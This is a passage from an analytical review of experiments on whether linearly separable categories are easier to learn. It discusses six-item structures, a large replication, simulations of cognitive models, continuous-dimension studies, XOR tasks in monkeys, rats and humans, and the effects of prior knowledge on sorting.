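Experiment 4 used the two six-item structures described earlier, which are closely related to the 1961 types. Adding 000 to category A and 111 to category B turns the LS structure into Type IV and the NLS structure into Type III. These two items are the typical members of the LS categories, and leaving them out lowers the structure ratio from 1.67 to 1.25 for the LS structure, but only from 1.40 to 1.25 for the NLS structure. Matching therefore isolates separability by removing the central items that an LS category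 would often have, so the result provides little evidence about LS categories that keep them.

Participants saw up to 18 blocks of six faces and stopped early if they completed two blocks in a row without an error. Levering, Conaway and Kurtz, in *Linear separability and human category learning*, report an average of 39.5 errors for the LS structure and 38 for the NLS structure. Someone who guessed throughout all 18 blocks would make about 54 errors. Someone who used only one feature, such as hair colour, would make 36, slightly fewer than the average for either group.

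Only 11 of the 32 participants reached the criterion. The experimenters counted those 11 as making no errors from then on, so the other 21 probably made many more errors than the average. Because those 21 never learned the categories, their errors can't show which categories are easier to learn as wholes.

The groups were also small, with 16 people each. Levering and colleagues calculated that an experiment of this size had a 26.5% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they later found. It would also have missed an equally large difference in the other direction, an LS advantage, about three times in four, so the null result is weak evidence that no such advantage exists. Researchers nonetheless used the result for decades as a benchmark for models of category learning.

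The photographs raise a further difficulty because most models assume that people perceive each feature separately and in the same way every time. Hair colour and hair length are both properties of the hair, so people may not perceive them separately, and there is good evidence that people perceive faces, including mouths, as wholes. The faces also changed from block to block, and no participant saw the same photograph twice. This variety makes it hard to fit models to the data, but it also prevented participants from succeeding by memorizing six pictures, as they could with simple shapes.

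### A larger replication

Levering and colleagues published their replication online in 2019 and in print in 2020. They kept the two structures from Experiment 4 and used the plain shapes and 25 blocks described earlier. They randomly assigned 270 students to the structures, 144 to LS and 126 to NLS.

| | LS | NLS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in training | 0.745 | 0.806 |
| Errors in 150 training decisions | 38 | 29 |
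| Accuracy on the six trained items at test | 0.838 | 0.923 |
| Untrained items put in the expected category | 0.537 | 0.56 |

The NLS structure was easier, with a significant difference in training (p < 0.001). The difference stayed about the same from the early blocks to the late ones, so a slow start doesn't explain it. Levering and colleagues believe they were the first to find a robust NLS advantage with structures fully matched on additive similarity. They also report a significant NLS advantage in a shorter paper on the same two structures, with 69 LS learners and 56 NLS learners.

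The effect is moderate, with a training gap of 6.1 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 9 points, estimated from the figures for spread. Scores varied much more within each group, with standard deviations of about 13 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen NLS learner would beat a randomly chosen LS learner about 63% of the time. Even a moderate NLS advantage is a problem for the prototype model, which predicts an LS advantage. The context model correctly predicts an NLS advantage, and with equally noticeable dimensions it allows a gap of just under six points, close to the one in training.

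### Exception items

The averages don't show whether NLS learners mastered the whole structure or just did well on the easy items. Performance on the exception items, 100 and 101, can settle this because a prototype learner would never master them.

During training, accuracy was 0.755 on the exception items and 0.832 on the other four. Exceptions were harder, as both prototype and exemplar models predict, but people were well above chance on them. In the final test, only 18 of the 126 NLS learners made any mistake on an exception item, and only three put both in the wrong category, so hardly anyone was using a linear rule by the end of training. Together with the overall accuracy, these counts imply that the gap had almost disappeared, with error rates of about 8% on the exceptions and 7% on the other items.

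The typical items 001 and 110 were the easiest to learn. People classified them more accurately than the intermediate items 011 and 010 in both training and the test, though the difference in the test was only just significant (p = 0.048). People did not rate the typical items as significantly more typical than the intermediate ones.

Not everyone followed the average pattern. Levering and colleagues scored each NLS learner by subtracting training accuracy on the other four items from accuracy on the exceptions, then used the scores to divide the learners into three groups. Of these learners, 32 had great trouble with the exceptions, 56 had slight trouble, and 38 had no particular trouble. Within the third group, 27 did better on the exceptions than on the other items. The third group did worse on the ordinary items and did not consistently rate any kind of item as more typical than the others.

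Levering and colleagues find this minority hard to explain with prototype, exemplar or rule-based accounts. They suggest that the learners memorized items one at a time, each in a single step, and happened to start with the exceptions. Another possibility is that these people learned as DIVA does, by noticing which features go together within each category. They would then find the exceptions clear and the typical items ambiguous, as explained earlier, but they should also have rated some items as more typical than others.

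The minority may not be a distinct kind of learner. Levering and colleagues acknowledge that the scores form a single bell curve, and they formed their groups by cutting it at half a standard deviation on either side of the average. A bell curve with the reported average and spread would put about 35 of the 126 learners above zero, slightly more than the number who did better on exceptions. People may simply vary in how hard they find the exceptions, with the minority at the far end of the range.

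The same data allow a test of the idea behind RULEX, that people use a one-feature rule and memorize the items that break it. Of the 88 learners who had at least slight trouble with exceptions, 56 made errors that fitted such a rule. The rule was on the third digit for 33 of them, the second for 12 and the first for 11. The experimenters varied which physical feature went with which digit, so true rule users should have been spread evenly over the three. But the two exception items are exactly the items that break the third-digit rule, so a person who learns by similarity will look like a user of that rule. If about a dozen people used each rule, about 35 of the 88 were rule users, and the other 20 or so who seemed to rely on the third digit were doing something else.

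### Items that nobody had studied

The final test also included 000 and 111. Someone who had learned the linearly separable structure as a linear rule should put 000 in A and 111 in B without hesitation.

The LS learners did so 53.7% of the time, which is not reliably different from guessing. Of the 144 learners, 55 gave the expected answer for both items, 45 gave the opposite answer for both, and 44 put the two items in the same category. The 67 learners who had made no mistakes on the trained items did no better, so even people who had mastered an LS structure showed no sign of using the weighted sum that makes it LS.

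The training could not have ruled out the answers of the 45 people who reversed both. With 000 in B and 111 in A, the six-item structure becomes Type VI, in which an item belongs to A if it has an odd number of 1s. So many people are unlikely to have worked out such a rule. They more probably guessed at one new item and gave the opposite answer for the other, because the two have no feature in common.

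This result is as much a problem for the context model as for prototype models. For the context model to match the LS learners' 84% accuracy on trained items, the similarity s for each mismatch must be about 0.1. At that value, the model puts 000 in A with a probability of 0.91. For the NLS structure, the corresponding prediction is about 0.65, and the observed value was 0.56. Levering and colleagues accept that prototype, exemplar and rule-based accounts all make a wrong prediction here.

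They describe the NLS learners' 56% as reliably better than chance, but the reported t of 16.4 is what a comparison with zero would give. Compared with 50%, the same average and spread give a t of about 1.8, which falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. There is little evidence that either group knew how to classify new items.

### Simulations

Levering and colleagues then asked which models could reproduce the learning curves. They simulated ALCOVE, SUSTAIN, DIVA and a version of ALCOVE that stored one prototype for each category instead of the separate items. This version let them test the prototype view while keeping everything else in ALCOVE, including learned attention. They tried both the average member and the most common value on each dimension as the prototype.

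The researchers ran each model over a wide grid of values for its four adjustable parameters and compared its accuracy in each block with the participants' average. At their best settings, ALCOVE, SUSTAIN and DIVA all learned the NLS structure faster than the LS structure. The prototype version learned the LS structure but failed on the NLS one.

A model can fit well at its best setting just because it is flexible enough to fit anything, so Levering and colleagues also looked at the predictions over the whole grid. ALCOVE, SUSTAIN and DIVA most often predicted an NLS advantage and never predicted an LS advantage, so an LS advantage in people would have contradicted all three. The prototype version most often predicted no difference, because at most settings it learned neither structure. Its prototypes lie some distance from the training items, so it has to generalize widely to classify them.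 It did not learn the NLS structure faster at any setting.

The shorter report by Levering and colleagues gives the best settings for three of the models. ALCOVE's learning rate for attention was zero, so the model produced the NLS advantage without shifting attention between features. Similarity between whole items was enough, as in the earlier hand calculation.

The simulations are strong evidence against pure prototype models of this task, but they do little to distinguish among the other models. The three successful models store different information, yet all fit the average curves. The researchers fitted only those averages and left the patterns of individuals and items for later work. A model could match the curves and still make wrong predictions about 000 and 111, where the LS learners did not generalize.

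### A shorter rule

All of these models explain the NLS advantage through similarity or through regularities within categories. Rosedahl and Ashby instead attribute it to the NLS structure's shorter rule, which by their count has a Boolean complexity of 5, compared with 8 for the linearly separable structure. On this view, separability does not contribute to the advantage.

The shorter formulas given earlier, which let 000 and 111 fall in either category, narrow the gap but do not close it. A learner who uses them and checks the colour first needs one more check for the NLS structure and may need two more for the LS structure.

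Rule length and similarity both predict the NLS advantage, so overall accuracy can't distinguish between the two explanations. The results for single items are more informative. Under the short NLS rule, every item takes two checks, so 100 and 101 should be no harder than the others, but most people found them harder. The rule also puts 000 in A and 111 in B, but the NLS learners were barely above chance on those items. Neither finding refutes the rule-length explanation, because people may reach a rule in stages or express it in another way. But Boolean complexity is a single number for a whole category structure, so it can't explain why some items in that structure are harder than others.

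Rosedahl and Ashby find further support in the similar error rates for Types III, IV and V. Their text mistakenly calls Type IV an NLS category at one point, although the sentence before correctly identifies it as LS. The argument still holds after this correction, because the error rate for Type IV falls between those for the two NLS types. If separability helped learners, Type IV would have the lowest error rate of the three.

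That comparison is better evidence against an effect of separability than for an effect of rule length. The shortest formulas for Types II and III are equally long, so the two types should be equally hard if rule length determines difficulty, but Type II was easier in the 1961 study. A measure based on rule length would also have to account for the number of features a learner needs to consider.

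Rosedahl and Ashby also count the null result of 1981 among the studies in which separability made no difference. But Experiment 4 used the same two structures as the replication, so Boolean complexity predicts an NLS advantage there too. The simplest way to reconcile the two results is that Experiment 4 had low power, and its averages slightly favoured the NLS structure.

### Memorizing six items

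In all of these experiments, people could have memorized the label for each of the six items without forming a category. *Straight talk about linear separability* partly raises this objection when it criticizes the use of poorly differentiated categories with few members. If people were only memorizing, it would hardly matter whether a category was LS, and the experiments would not show how people learn categories like "bird".

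Levering and colleagues grant that pure memorization could explain why the 1981 experiment found no difference. They suspect that some of their own participants also relied on it, including the minority who found the exceptions easy, but they argue that most can't have. If participants had learned each item as a separate fact, without confusing similar items, the six items would have been equally hard to learn in either structure, and the typical items would have been no easier than the exceptions. Instead, the NLS structure was clearly easier, and most NLS learners found the exceptions hardest.

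The reply works against that all-or-none kind of memorization. It is less effective against a milder version, in which people memorize the items but sometimes confuse similar ones. This version is close to what the context model describes, and it produces both the NLS advantage and the difficulty with exceptions. The LS structure has more pairs of similar items with different labels, so there are more chances for a mix-up to cause a classification error. Someone who learned this way would find the NLS structure easier without knowing what the members of a category have in common.

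The answers for 000 and 111 fit that description fairly well. Nearly half of the LS learners sorted all six trained items without a mistake, but as a group they were at chance on these two new items, which anyone with a general notion of the categories should have been able to sort. This doesn't establish that they had learned nothing general, since they had only one attempt at each new item and no feedback. Still, the experiment gives better evidence about which sets of six labels people confuse than about which kinds of category they can grasp. Categories with too many members to memorize would be a better test of what kinds people can grasp.

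## Experiments with larger categories, continuous dimensions and other species

If people rely on prototypes only when a category is large or has a clear centre, experiments with six items would miss an LS advantage. Other researchers enlarged the categories, replaced two-valued features with continuous ones, or tested animals, which cannot put a rule into words. Several found NLS structures harder to learn, but the structures they compared usually differed in other ways besides separability.

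### Larger and better differentiated categories

In *Straight talk about linear separability*, J. David Smith and two colleagues repeated earlier experiments, using categories that had more members and were easier to tell apart. They cautiously concluded that prototypes and a linear separability constraint may have more influence on such categories. Rosedahl and Ashby nevertheless list the work among the studies that found LS and NLS categories equally difficult. They add in a footnote that participants did poorly on the exception items and so may have been using a linear strategy.

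Both readings can be right. Take two categories of seven items, with six digits for each item:

| Category | Typical item | Items one digit away | Exception item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 000000 | 100000, 010000, 001000, 000010, 000001 | 111101 |
| B | 111111 | 011111, 101111, 110111, 111011, 111110 | 000100 |

These categories are NLS because the A items 000010 and 111101 add up to 111111, and so do the B items 111011 and 000100. Their structure ratio is 190/104, or about 1.8, compared with 1.25 for the six-item structures. Someone who compares each item with the two typical members gets 12 of the 14 right (86%) without learning the exceptions. The same approach gives 67% on the six-item NLS structure. When exceptions are this rare, people can score about as well on NLS categories as on LS ones without having mastered the NLS categories, so researchers need to report accuracy on the exceptions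 separately.

As with the six-item structure, the context model predicts more errors on the exceptions than on the other items. With s = 0.3, it predicts a correct answer with a probability of 0.58 for the exceptions and about 0.9 for the other items. The exception 111101 differs from six of the B items in only one or two digits, but from every other A item in at least four. When s is above about 0.37, the model predicts more wrong answers than right ones for the exceptions, whereas in the six-item NLS structure this happens only above 0.62.

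Prototype and exemplar models make different predictions about what practice can achieve, so it helps to track learning over time. In *Prototypes in the Mist* (1998), Smith and Minda examined whether learning takes a different course with different category structures. They distinguished an early stage, in which people learn a category's general structure, from a later one, in which they can also handle its exceptions. In *Stages of Category Learning in Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) and Humans (Homo sapiens)* (2010), Smith, Chapman and Redford found that both species improved more on typical items than on exceptions early in training, and mastered the exceptions later. An experiment that stops early could therefore find an advantage for linearly separable categories that would shrink with more practice.

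Mark Blair and Donald Homa varied category size in an experiment published in 2001. Participants learned four categories at once, each with either three or nine patterns. The categories were either LS or NLS, and Blair and Homa kept their overall structure equivalent. The LS categories were easier to learn. Blair and Homa also analyzed participants individually and found that more of them behaved as if constrained by linear separability when the categories had nine patterns than when they had three. An exemplar model could not account for many of the results. This is more direct evidence that size matters than the 1997 experiments, which changed size and differentiation together.

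Rosedahl and Ashby object that using four categories complicates the definition of separability. Two categories are linearly separable if one straight boundary can divide them. With more than two, a researcher could require a straight boundary between every pair, or one between each category and all the others combined. Three clusters in a row meet the first requirement but fail the second, because no single straight line separates the middle cluster from both neighbours.

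Rosedahl and Ashby describe the experiment as a prototype-distortion task, in which an experimenter makes the members of a category by randomly altering one typical pattern. The best-known patterns consist of nine dots, whose positions take 18 numbers to describe. In a space of 18 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always divide 12 patterns into any two groups, so four categories of three patterns each will nearly always be linearly separable by the dots' coordinates. To call such categories NLS, an experimenter needs a coarser description of the patterns, such as which typical pattern each one resembles most.

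Rosedahl and Ashby nonetheless accept that separability may matter in this kind of task, and they warn against extending their null result to it. They suggest that people may learn such categories through repetition priming, in which seeing a stimulus makes it easier to process the same stimulus, or a similar one, later on. Priming has more opportunity to work when patterns have many dimensions, because far more patterns can then lie close to the typical one. A point has room for only 2 nearest neighbours in one dimension, but for 240 in 8 dimensions and 196,560 in 24. Rosedahl and Ashby leave the question of whether separability helps priming to future research.

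### Categories on continuous dimensions

Rosedahl and Ashby reviewed the earlier literature and found that almost all studies with two-valued features had reported either an NLS advantage or no difference. Only two studies had consistently found an LS advantage. Both used continuous dimensions, and one was Blair and Homa's experiment with four categories.

The other was a 2001 study by Todd Maddox and Vincent Filoteo of category learning in patients with Parkinson's disease, which damages the striatum. They compared a simple linear rule with a complex nonlinear one and concluded that NLS categories are harder to learn. But they had designed the study for another purpose, and the best possible accuracy differed between the two conditions.

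That difference makes the scores hard to compare. Suppose the best rule is right 95% of the time for one pair of categories and 85% for another, because the second pair overlaps more. Two people, one on each pair, who both fall five points short of the best rule will score 90% and 80%, although they have learned equally well. Overlap also makes the feedback less reliable, because people who apply the best rule are sometimes marked wrong. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of a curved boundary from the effect of overlap.

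Conaway and Kurtz (2015), in *Exemplar models can't see the forest for the trees*, compared three category structures with the same distances between items, both within and between categories. Each structure had eight items in a 9-by-9 space and required learners to attend to both dimensions. A diagonal line separated the categories in one structure, but no straight line could separate them in the other two.

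People who trained on the diagonal structure learned significantly better and generalized significantly better to new items. ALCOVE could not reproduce this, because it learns from the distances between items and so should learn all three structures at the same speed. This prediction holds only if the structures match in their whole set of distances, not just the averages, since ALCOVE gives close neighbours extra weight. DIVA, the autoencoder that learns to reconstruct the members of each category, fitted the results well.

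The result is good evidence that similarity between pairs of items does not fully determine difficulty, but weaker evidence that separability is the other factor. DIVA implies an NLS advantage for the six-item structures, yet it reproduced an LS advantage here. In both cases it can use regularities among the features of a category's members. For example, if a category's items lie along a diagonal, an item's position on one dimension roughly determines its position on the other. Conaway and Kurtz published the experiment as a one-paragraph conference abstract without accuracies or numbers of participants, so readers cannot judge the size of the LS advantage from it.

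### Striped discs with a straight or curved boundary

In Experiment 1, Rosedahl and Ashby used information-integration categories and tried to keep everything except the shape of the category boundary the same across three conditions. They divided 120 students equally among the conditions, and each student classified 600 striped discs with immediate feedback. The researchers sampled the discs at random from each category's region, so students could not rely on memorizing a few items.

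The short LS condition had two cigar-shaped categories, each 50 units long and 10 wide, on either side of a diagonal boundary. For the long LS condition, the researchers stretched both categories to 80 units, parallel to the boundary, which does not change the best rule. In the NLS condition, the boundary was a parabola rotated 45 degrees, with one category inside the bend and the other outside. They matched the NLS and short LS conditions on the Striatal Difficulty Measure, their ratio of between-category to within-category similarity.

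| | Short LS | NLS | Long LS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted difficulty | 0.571 | 0.574 | 0.585 |
| Participants | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Participants with the intended kind of strategy | 23 | 29 | 23 |
| Accuracy of those participants in the last 100 trials | 85% | 82% | 77% |

Among all 120 students, accuracy in the last 100 trials was almost identical in the short LS and NLS conditions (p = 0.85). Accuracy was lower in the long LS condition, where students made errors on 32% of trials, compared with 23% in the short LS condition. Rosedahl and Ashby also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. The Bayes factor was 5.9 in favour of no difference between the short LS and NLS conditions, and 12.6 and 19.2 in favour of a difference between the long LS condition and the other two.

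The researchers fitted models to each student's last 200 responses and classified the student as guessing, using a simple verbal rule, or combining the two dimensions as the task required. Only 75 of the 120 were classified as combining the dimensions. Among them, short LS learners were three points more accurate than NLS learners. The difference was not significant (p = 0.2), but the Bayes factor in favour of no difference dropped to 2.27, which is weak evidence.

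The reported t value implies that the 95% confidence interval for that three-point difference runs from about two points in favour of NLS to about eight in favour of LS. If scores among all the students varied as much as they did in the comparison of the two LS conditions, the data for all the students would also be compatible with a real difference of five or six points in either direction. Levering and colleagues found an NLS advantage of about that size with six items.

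The conclusion also depends on matching the conditions by predicted difficulty rather than length. To give the NLS condition the same difficulty as the short LS condition on the Striatal Difficulty Measure, the researchers had to make its curved boundary 90 units long. The long LS categories were closer to it in length, at 80 units, and people found them harder than the NLS categories. Had the researchers matched the conditions on length, they could have reported an NLS advantage from the same data. The Striatal Difficulty Measure was a reasonable choice because it had already predicted difficulty well in other experiments, but the interpretation of the null result depends on its accuracy.

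Two of the supporting analyses are weaker than they look. The measure accounts for 99% of the variation in error rates across the three conditions, but a straight line will usually fit three points well when two of them nearly coincide. In a model of every response, adding separability barely improved the fit (a Bayes factor of 1.6), while adding predicted difficulty improved it greatly (59,874). But the separability term groups the short and long LS conditions, which differ in difficulty for another reason, so it was unlikely to improve the fit much.

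The gap between the categories may also have differed between conditions. Rosedahl and Ashby state that it was equally wide in the short LS and NLS conditions, and they give it as 10 units for the LS condition. But they describe discarding every NLS disc less than 10 units from the curve, which would leave a gap of 20 units. This may be a slip in the description. If the description is accurate, the wider gap gave NLS learners an advantage that could have hidden a real difficulty in learning the curved boundary.

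People did worse when the LS categories were long. If they learned by estimating the slope and position of a straight boundary, longer categories should have helped them, just as it is easier to draw a line accurately through points that are far apart. The result fits the authors' view that people learn such categories without assuming any particular shape of boundary, in which case it should not matter whether the boundary is straight.

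Rosedahl and Ashby argue that their measure makes essentially the same predictions about difficulty as exemplar models do. Conaway and Kurtz's result is therefore a problem for the measure as well as for ALCOVE, unless learning eight fixed items differs from learning categories whose members keep changing.

### The same categories turned through 45 degrees

In Experiment 2, Rosedahl and Ashby turned the LS categories so that the boundary ran parallel to one of the dimensions. A learner could then succeed with a rule about stripe width alone or angle alone. They tested 80 students on short or long categories that were 10 units apart or touching.

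Stretching the categories no longer made any difference. Accuracy in the final block was about 94% when there was a gap between the categories and 82% when they touched. Rotating the categories had a large effect. The short LS categories with a gap were the same shape in both experiments, but final accuracy was about 77% with a diagonal boundary and 94% with one parallel to a dimension. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different groups of students, but the 17-point difference between these two sets of LS categories is far larger than any difference between the straight and curved boundaries.

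Pigeons do not seem to share the human preference for one-dimensional rules. Smith, Berg and colleagues (2012), in *Implicit and Explicit Categorization*, reviewed experiments with four species that compared one-dimensional rules with tasks that require combining two dimensions. Humans and monkeys learned the one-dimensional rules faster, while pigeons learned both kinds of task equally fast. The advantage of a one-dimensional rule therefore depends on the species, and an experiment that uses such a rule for its linearly separable category will overstate how much separability helps people learn.

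### Exclusive-or in monkeys and people

A purely additive learner fails completely on XOR, so XOR is a natural test for animals. In *Category learning in rhesus monkeys*, Smith and his colleagues gave monkeys the six tasks from the 1961 study, including XOR. Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *Monkeys and Humans Form Categories in Strikingly Different Ways, New Research Shows* (2004) that he wanted to know whether language or consciousness lets people categorize in more powerful ways than animals do.

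In *The Learning of Exclusive-or Categories by Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) and Humans*, Smith, Coutinho and Couchman (2011) tested both species on exclusive-or (XOR) tasks with three different numbers of stimulus dimensions. The stimuli included two-coloured discs. Green-yellow and blue-red discs belonged to one category, and blue-yellow and green-red discs to the other, so no single colour identified the category. Both species kept making errors for a long time. People eventually learned the categories, and monkeys learned them less well. Smith and his colleagues concluded that both species have a linear separability constraint, which people sometimes overcome by using language.

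XOR is hard to learn, but a linear constraint is not the only possible explanation. The two kinds of disc in each category share no colour, but each shares one colour with each kind in the other category. Any learner that generalizes between similar items will struggle with this arrangement. With s = 0.3 and equal attention to both halves of the disc, the context model predicts a 0.64 probability of a correct answer for XOR and 0.77 for a rule about one half. The context model has no linear constraint, so slow learning of XOR cannot establish that monkeys or people have one.

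Smith, Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptual Anchoring Dissociates Implicit and Explicit Category Learning*, tested the suggestion about language more directly. They compared XOR tasks that they had matched perfectly, except that only some offered concepts that people could easily put into words. When such a concept was available, people learned suddenly, as if they had hit on the answer; otherwise they learned gradually. All the tasks were NLS, so separability cannot explain the difference. The availability of such concepts may help explain why people learn the XOR of colour and shape quite quickly in some experiments but struggle with two-coloured discs in others.

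### Rats and a symmetrical figure

An experiment by Bossens and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Linear and Non-Linear Visual Feature Learning in Rat and Humans*, shows how far a helpful concept can reverse the usual order of difficulty. They used four figures, each a vertical bar with a left and a right arm. Each arm was near the top or the bottom. In the linear task, the height of the right arm determined the answer. In the nonlinear task, the correct figures were those with both arms at the same height, which is the complement of XOR.

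Twelve rats, six in each task, chose between two figures on a touchscreen. All six rats in the linear task reached the criterion, after about 20 daily sessions on average, but none in the nonlinear task did. Three of the rats in the nonlinear task had seen all the pairs of figures from the start and were still performing at chance after about 37 sessions.

The 34 students who did a version of the same tasks showed the opposite pattern. They needed 47 trials on average for the linear task but 24 for the nonlinear one (p = 0.004). The experimenters ended training when accuracy over the last 20 trials passed 80%, so many students in the nonlinear task must have found the answer almost at once. Figures with arms at the same height are symmetrical, and people notice symmetry easily. Someone who sees symmetry as a single feature can solve the nonlinear task with a one-feature rule.

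Some of the rats started with a linear rule. Three rats in the nonlinear task first learned to choose between two figures, then did worse than chance on a second pair, as they would if they had carried over a rule about one arm. But rats that trained on all the pairs together ended up at chance on every pair, whereas a linear rule would have made them right on some and wrong on others. Bossens and Op de Beeck consider that rats may be unable to overcome a linear constraint, may not detect symmetry, or may rely on overall similarity. Relying on overall similarity would mislead them, because the two symmetrical figures look less like each other than like the asymmetrical ones. It is also unclear why the rats did not memorize the figures, since there were only four.

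Other animals do better. Bossens and Op de Beeck describe a 2006 experiment in which pigeons had trouble with exception items among coloured circles but eventually learned them. If these animals have a linear constraint, it slows their learning but does not prevent it.

### Natural images and random categories

Most of these animals learned artificial stimuli. In *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three monkeys to sort photographs of objects by more than ten rules, such as animate versus inanimate and mammal versus non-mammal. In the first task, with 96 photographs, the monkeys reached about 90% correct within four to six days. They also sorted new photographs well, including kinds of object not seen in training, so they had not merely memorized the answers.

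The researchers then assigned 96 new photographs to two groups at random. The monkeys learned these groups too, but much more slowly. In another control task, the researchers assigned whole kinds of object at random, so that all bottles, for example, went in the same group. The monkeys also learned these groups more slowly, and they did poorly on new photographs of the same kinds of object.

Although the study did not compare LS with NLS categories, it bears on how much separability can explain. A photograph has thousands of pixels, so a weighted sum of pixel values could almost certainly have sorted even the random groups without error. Those groups were therefore LS in terms of pixels, but they were still hard to learn. The photographs in each group shared no property that the monkeys could learn and apply to other photographs.

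### Explanations for the conflicting results

The contrast that Rosedahl and Ashby noticed between two-valued and continuous features does not explain the results well. Their own experiment used continuous dimensions and found no advantage for linearly separable categories, while people in Smith's 1997 experiments had trouble with exceptions even though the features were two-valued. None of these experiments changed the type of feature while keeping the category structure the same.

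There is better evidence that category size matters, since Blair and Homa found more signs of a linear constraint with nine patterns per category than with three. A plausible reason is that people can easily remember two exceptions among six recurring items, but find it much harder to pick out a few among 36 patterns. Rosedahl and Ashby's second experiment showed that the distance between categories also matters. But they varied it only for straight boundaries, so their results do not show whether a wider gap helps LS learners more than NLS learners.

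The shape of the boundary may matter more than whether it is straight. With Rosedahl and Ashby's parabola, each category stays in one piece, and a disc's close neighbours nearly always belong to its own category. XOR splits each category into two parts, and each part is closer to members of the other category than to the rest of its own. Both structures are NLS, but a learner who generalizes to similar items can cope much better with the parabola. This could explain why people had little or no extra difficulty with a curved boundary but lasting trouble with XOR. A direct test would compare a straight boundary, a smooth curve and a split category using the same items and the same amount of training.

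The strategy explanation has the clearest experimental support, because the 2021 study changed the availability of a verbal concept without changing the XOR structure. It also fits the students' success with symmetrical figures. It explains Conaway and Kurtz's result less easily, unless the diagonal boundary was simpler to describe than the alternatives.

How easily people can pick out the exceptions may matter too. *Memory, perceptual, and motor costs affect the strength of categorical encoding* (Cesanek, Flanagan and Wolpert, 2023) offers a parallel from weight judgement. Participants set the force needed to hold up on-screen cylinders of different sizes. Four cylinders had the same density, so their weight increased linearly with size. A fifth, of middling size, was heavier than the largest of the others. When all five had the same colour, most people kept treating the fifth as if it fitted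 the pattern of the other four, despite repeated large errors. On a scale where 100% means ignoring the difference entirely and 0% means learning every weight perfectly, they averaged 89%. Giving each cylinder a distinct colour reduced this to 60%, but shades of turquoise that changed gradually with size made almost no difference. Participants predicted a quantity instead of choosing a category, so the task doesn't test linear separability. But it suggests that people who fail on exceptions may be unable to tell them apart from the regular items, and that an experimenter can change this without changing the structure of the categories.

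## Experiments that change the learner's knowledge or task

In most of the experiments described so far, the features had no obvious connection, and participants had little reason to expect one kind of category over another. Outside the laboratory, people usually know something about the things they sort. Several researchers have therefore kept the category structure fixed and changed what the features meant, what participants were told beforehand, or what they had to do. The same structure was often easy in one version and hard in another.

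### Hammers and house painters

In *Linear separability and concept learning*, Wattenmaker, Dewey, Murphy and Medin (1986) taught people linearly separable categories of objects with features such as "easy to grasp" and "made of metal", which seem to have little in common. They told one group that the category had to do with whether an object would make a good hammer. Waldmann and colleagues, who describe the experiment, report that this group learned much more readily than a group without the hint.

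The hint probably helped because it let learners work out which value of each feature counts in a category's favour, which they have to know to use a weighted sum. With four two-valued features, there are 16 possible combinations of favourable values. Someone who is thinking about hammers can pick out the right one at once, and then only has to find out how many favourable features an item needs.

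Another of their experiments shows that knowledge can also help people learn an NLS structure. Participants classified people as house painters or construction workers. The researchers compared two of the 1961 structures, Type IV (LS) and Type II (NLS). The LS task was easier without a hint, but the NLS task was easier when participants heard that painters may be interior or exterior painters.

In the NLS task, some painters worked inside all year round, while others worked outside but not in winter. The construction workers therefore worked either inside but not in winter or outside all year round. Neither feature alone distinguished the jobs, since half the people in each job worked inside and half worked all year. But a learner who knows there are two sorts of painter can see why the features go together, because cold weather stops outdoor painting but not indoor painting. The learner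 can then classify each person by whether the season fits the place.

The group without the hint also had relevant knowledge. Waldmann and colleagues explain that in the LS task, participants only had to add up features characteristic of each job. This may be why the order of difficulty without the hint was the opposite of that in the 1961 study, where people learned Type II faster. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of knowledge and doesn't show which structure is easier for someone without relevant knowledge.

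### Sorting descriptions of people and objects

If knowledge matters this much, separability might help with some topics and not with others. Wattenmaker and Schwertz (1993), in *Linear Separability as a Constraint on Information Integration*, expected it to help more when people judge other people than when they judge objects. They argued that people can easily reconcile contradictory facts about a person, such as being both happy and sad, and can more easily see what various traits have in common. When people judge an object, they can compare it with many familiar examples, so relations between its features may affect how similar it seems to them.

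In six experiments, participants divided eight descriptions into two groups of four. Each description had four features, and the researchers built them all from the same pattern:

- 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111 have three features typical of a category and one that is not.
- 0001, 0010, 0100 and 1000 have one typical feature and three that are not.

For example, a candidate for the category "extroverted" might be lively, talkative, friendly and timid. A candidate hammer might be easy to grasp, have a flat surface, weigh two pounds and be five feet long. Each participant sorted one set of people and one set of objects without feedback. The researchers counted how often participants grouped together the four items that had three typical features, which they called a Summation sort.

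| Participants | Social categories | Summation sorts | Object categories | Summation sorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | extroverted or not | 77% | hammer or not | 35% |
| 16 | extroverted or not | 69% | hammer or not | 19% |
| 76 | active or passive | 50% | animal or furniture | 28% |
| 26 | cautious or not | 46% | car or airplane | 4% |
| 24 | cautious or not | 79% | bird or not | 50% |
| 28 | cautious or not | 57% | bird or not | 25% |

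All six differences were statistically significant. Across the six experiments, about 60% of the social sorts and 28% of the object sorts were Summation sorts. There are 70 ways to choose which four items go in a category, so random sorting would produce a Summation sort less than 2% of the time. People therefore added up the features of objects fairly often too.

Participants' descriptions of their strategies were consistent with the counts. Many said they had summed typical features for people, but few said they had done so for objects. With objects, they reported thinking of similar things they knew, using a single feature, or considering features in pairs. One participant said a heavy object would do if it was easy to grasp.

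Sorting objects by a single feature produces LS categories, although Wattenmaker and Schwertz wrote that all these object strategies are inconsistent with forming them. If someone puts every light object in one group and every heavy object in the other, a weighted sum that counts only heaviness reproduces the sort exactly. The experiments therefore measure how often people combine several features by adding them, which is a narrower question than whether their categories are LS.

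The choice of features may also help explain the difference. One of the candidate hammers weighed sixty pounds, which would make it useless whatever its other features, whereas a timid person can still be fairly extroverted. As with Medin and Schaffer's mannequin, one mismatch can outweigh several matches. People might add up features more often for an object category whose features all matter to a similar degree.

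In *Domains, Knowledge Structures, and Integration Strategies*, Wattenmaker (1995) tested other materials. In one experiment, 50 people sorted social events, such as rock concerts and poetry readings, and ordinary objects. Summation sorts made up 48% of the social sorts and 12% of the object sorts. Another experiment, with 96 people, used properties such as "fragile" and "valuable" as the object categories. Among each person's first sorts, Summation sorts made up 83% of those with personality traits and 45% of those with object properties. In his journal article on this research, also from 1995, seven sorting experiments produced 201 Summation sorts with social materials and 97 with objects.

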